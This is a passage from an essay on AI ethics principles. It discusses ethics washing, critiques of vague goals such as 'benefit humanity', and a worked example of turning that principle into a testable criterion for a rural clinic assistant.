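Mittelstadt thinks AI developers have not yet been through turning points comparable to those in medicine. The American Medical Association's first code, of 1847, took a paternalistic approach to maximising benefits to patients. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazis' medical experiments, and the Belmont Report followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Over time the medical profession gave more weight to patients' own choices.

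Mittelstadt acknowledges that hospitals and drug companies need money too, but strict regulation protects patients from some of the financial pressure. His point about accountability has become slightly weaker since 2019, because the EU's AI Act now gives developers legal duties. The difference in aims will be harder to remove. A landlord who buys software to screen tenants wants to avoid risky ones, while the tenants want homes. Mittelstadt therefore expects people to compete over what the principles mean in practice.

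"Do good" is no more precise in a hospital than in an AI laboratory, but it works better there because committees, regulators and courts keep deciding what it requires. Vague wording is therefore only part of the problem, and a sharper definition might change little without institutions to apply it. AI principles should also be easier to apply in fields that already have such institutions, such as medicine. For other fields, Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as face recognition for the police, and studying real cases inside companies to establish precedents.

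### Promises instead of laws

The most cynical complaint is about motives. Signing a vague principle commits a company or government to almost nothing, because nobody can enforce it. Signing also makes them look responsible and gives lawmakers a reason to wait. Those who want to avoid binding rules therefore have at least as much reason to sign as anyone else, and the public may get vague principles instead of rules that protect it.

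Mittelstadt and Munn both make this argument, and Munn uses the common term "ethics washing". One of his examples is a council of outside experts that Google announced in 2019. The council was meant to review Google's AI projects but had no power to stop them. Google dissolved it little more than a week later, after employees objected to one of its members. Munn also thinks that work on principles takes money and people away from more effective work.

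A company's signature is better evidence of sincerity when signing costs money. Suppose 40 of 100 companies intend to change how they work. If signing is free, all 100 sign, and the chance that a given signatory is sincere is still 40 per cent. If signatories must pay for an outside audit and publish it, perhaps all 40 sincere companies sign but only 5 of the others. The chance that a given signatory is sincere is then 40 in 45, or 89 per cent.

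The replies to the earlier complaints don't answer this one, which is about insincere signatories. They explain why a sincere signatory might want open wording, citing joint action, case-by-case specification, the risk of gaming and freedom to define a good life. A better reply is that principles don't always replace law, since the rights assessment in the European experts' guidelines became a duty under the AI Act. But nobody can tell from this case whether the guidelines led to the law sooner or gave companies a few more years without it.

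Munn's word "useless" is still too strong. He recommends more work on auditing, but auditors need a standard, and any standard depends on a view of what AI should achieve. The complaint is most convincing when a signatory opposes every attempt to write such a standard.

### Would a precise goal be enough?

Tasioulas would object to requiring developers to maximise well-being even if drafters could define it precisely and measure it perfectly. He criticises the idea that the right action is whatever satisfies human preferences most, a view he finds in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and among many economists. Some preferences are racist, misinformed or formed under oppression. A better measure of well-being could correct for that, but the rest of his objection applies to maximising any total.

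Deciding by total benefit can override individual rights, as in the case of the Roman crowd and the lions. It also requires all values to fit on one scale. Someone choosing between teaching and surgery may have two good options and no best one, and Tasioulas thinks public decisions are often like this. A system that always calculates a single best answer would then be more precise than the values allow.

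People also care about how others reach decisions. A patient who needs a cancer diagnosis mostly wants it to be accurate and may not mind whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. But in criminal sentencing, Tasioulas thinks something would be lost even if a robot judge were less biased than a human one, because the defendant would no longer be answering to a fellow citizen who can give intelligible reasons and be held to account.

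Participation matters in a similar way because, for Tasioulas, well-being consists mainly of taking part successfully in worthwhile activities. A government could make everyone feel better by putting a happiness drug in the water supply, but the people who drank it would not have done anything. If AI removes most jobs, a basic income would therefore not be enough unless people could find the same fulfilment in something else, such as art or friendship.

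A supporter of maximising well-being can deal with the happiness drug by adopting an objective list theory that includes participation. The robot judge is a harder case, because being answerable to one another is a relation between citizens and may not make anyone's life go better. But other considerations may outweigh it. If human judges gave one ethnic group sentences 20 per cent longer for the same crimes and the machine did not, many defendants from that group would probably choose the machine. Tasioulas says there is no guarantee of a single best balance. His objection is a strong reason to combine any measure with rights and fair procedures, though it does not justify leaving goals vague.

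### Rewriting "AI should benefit humanity"

Suppose a health ministry wants to apply "AI should benefit humanity" to an AI assistant that helps nurses in rural clinics treat high blood pressure. Officials make six additions:

| Question | Addition | What becomes testable | Who might stop agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | Rural patients in the poorest two fifths of the population | Officials know whose results to check | People who would put the urban poor first, or treat all patients alike |
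| What? | More of them have their blood pressure under control | A nurse can measure it with a cuff | People who think mental health is more urgent |
| Compared with what? | At least 5 percentage points more than in similar clinics without the assistant | Officials can separate the assistant's effect from other changes | The supplier, and clinics that have to wait for the assistant |
| By when? | Within three years | The project can fail on a known date | People who expect the main benefits later |
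| Judged by whom? | The national statistics office, which publishes the results | The ministry and the supplier no longer judge themselves | Ministers who want to control the news |
| Within which limits? | Nurses decide on treatment, and patients who refuse to share data get the same care | An inspector can find a breach even when the average is good | People who would give up some privacy or human control to save more lives |

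The ministry draws lots to decide which clinics get the assistant. After three years, the statistics office publishes the share of patients whose blood pressure is under control:

| Patients | Number in each group of clinics | At the start | Later, with the assistant | Later, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest two fifths | 4,000 | 25% | 31% | 31% |
| Others | 6,000 | 35% | 51% | 41% |
| All | 10,000 | 31% | 43% | 37% |

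Under the original sentence, the minister could call this a benefit to humanity and nobody could prove otherwise. If the criterion were only that more patients have their blood pressure under control, the project would pass with a rise of 12 points. The comparison shows that half of that rise would have happened anyway, but the other 6 points still exceed the required 5. The project fails only when officials apply the comparison to the poorest patients, who did no better with the assistant than without it. If officials had named these patients but left out the comparison, they would have seen a rise from 25 to 31 per cent and declared success.

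Chance probably doesn't explain the difference. With 4,000 poorer patients in each group, it would rarely shift the difference by more than 2 or 3 points, unless the clinics varied a great deal. Officials can now look for the cause. The assistant may be recommending drugs that poorer patients can't afford, in which case the ministry could subsidise those drugs.

The limits can change the verdict too. Suppose the supplier had secretly used patients' phone records to find those who were skipping their medicine, and raised the figure for the poorest patients to 38 per cent. The project would beat the target by 2 points, but it would still fail because patients had no chance to refuse.

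Each addition loses some supporters. If each kept 90 per cent of those remaining, 53 per cent would be left after all six. The second addition would already take support below the 90 per cent that the Asilomar organisers required. The real loss might be smaller, since people who object to one addition often object to others.

But the ministry only needs nurses, patients' groups, the supplier and parliament to accept one criterion for one project, and, as Sunstein's work suggests, they can do so for different reasons. The finance minister may want to spend less on treating strokes, while a lawyer may care about the right to health. If patients help choose the outcome, the ministry also meets part of Tasioulas's demand for participation. It can keep the original sentence as a statement of purpose, so that people can still object if officials chose blood pressure mainly because it was easy to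 measure.
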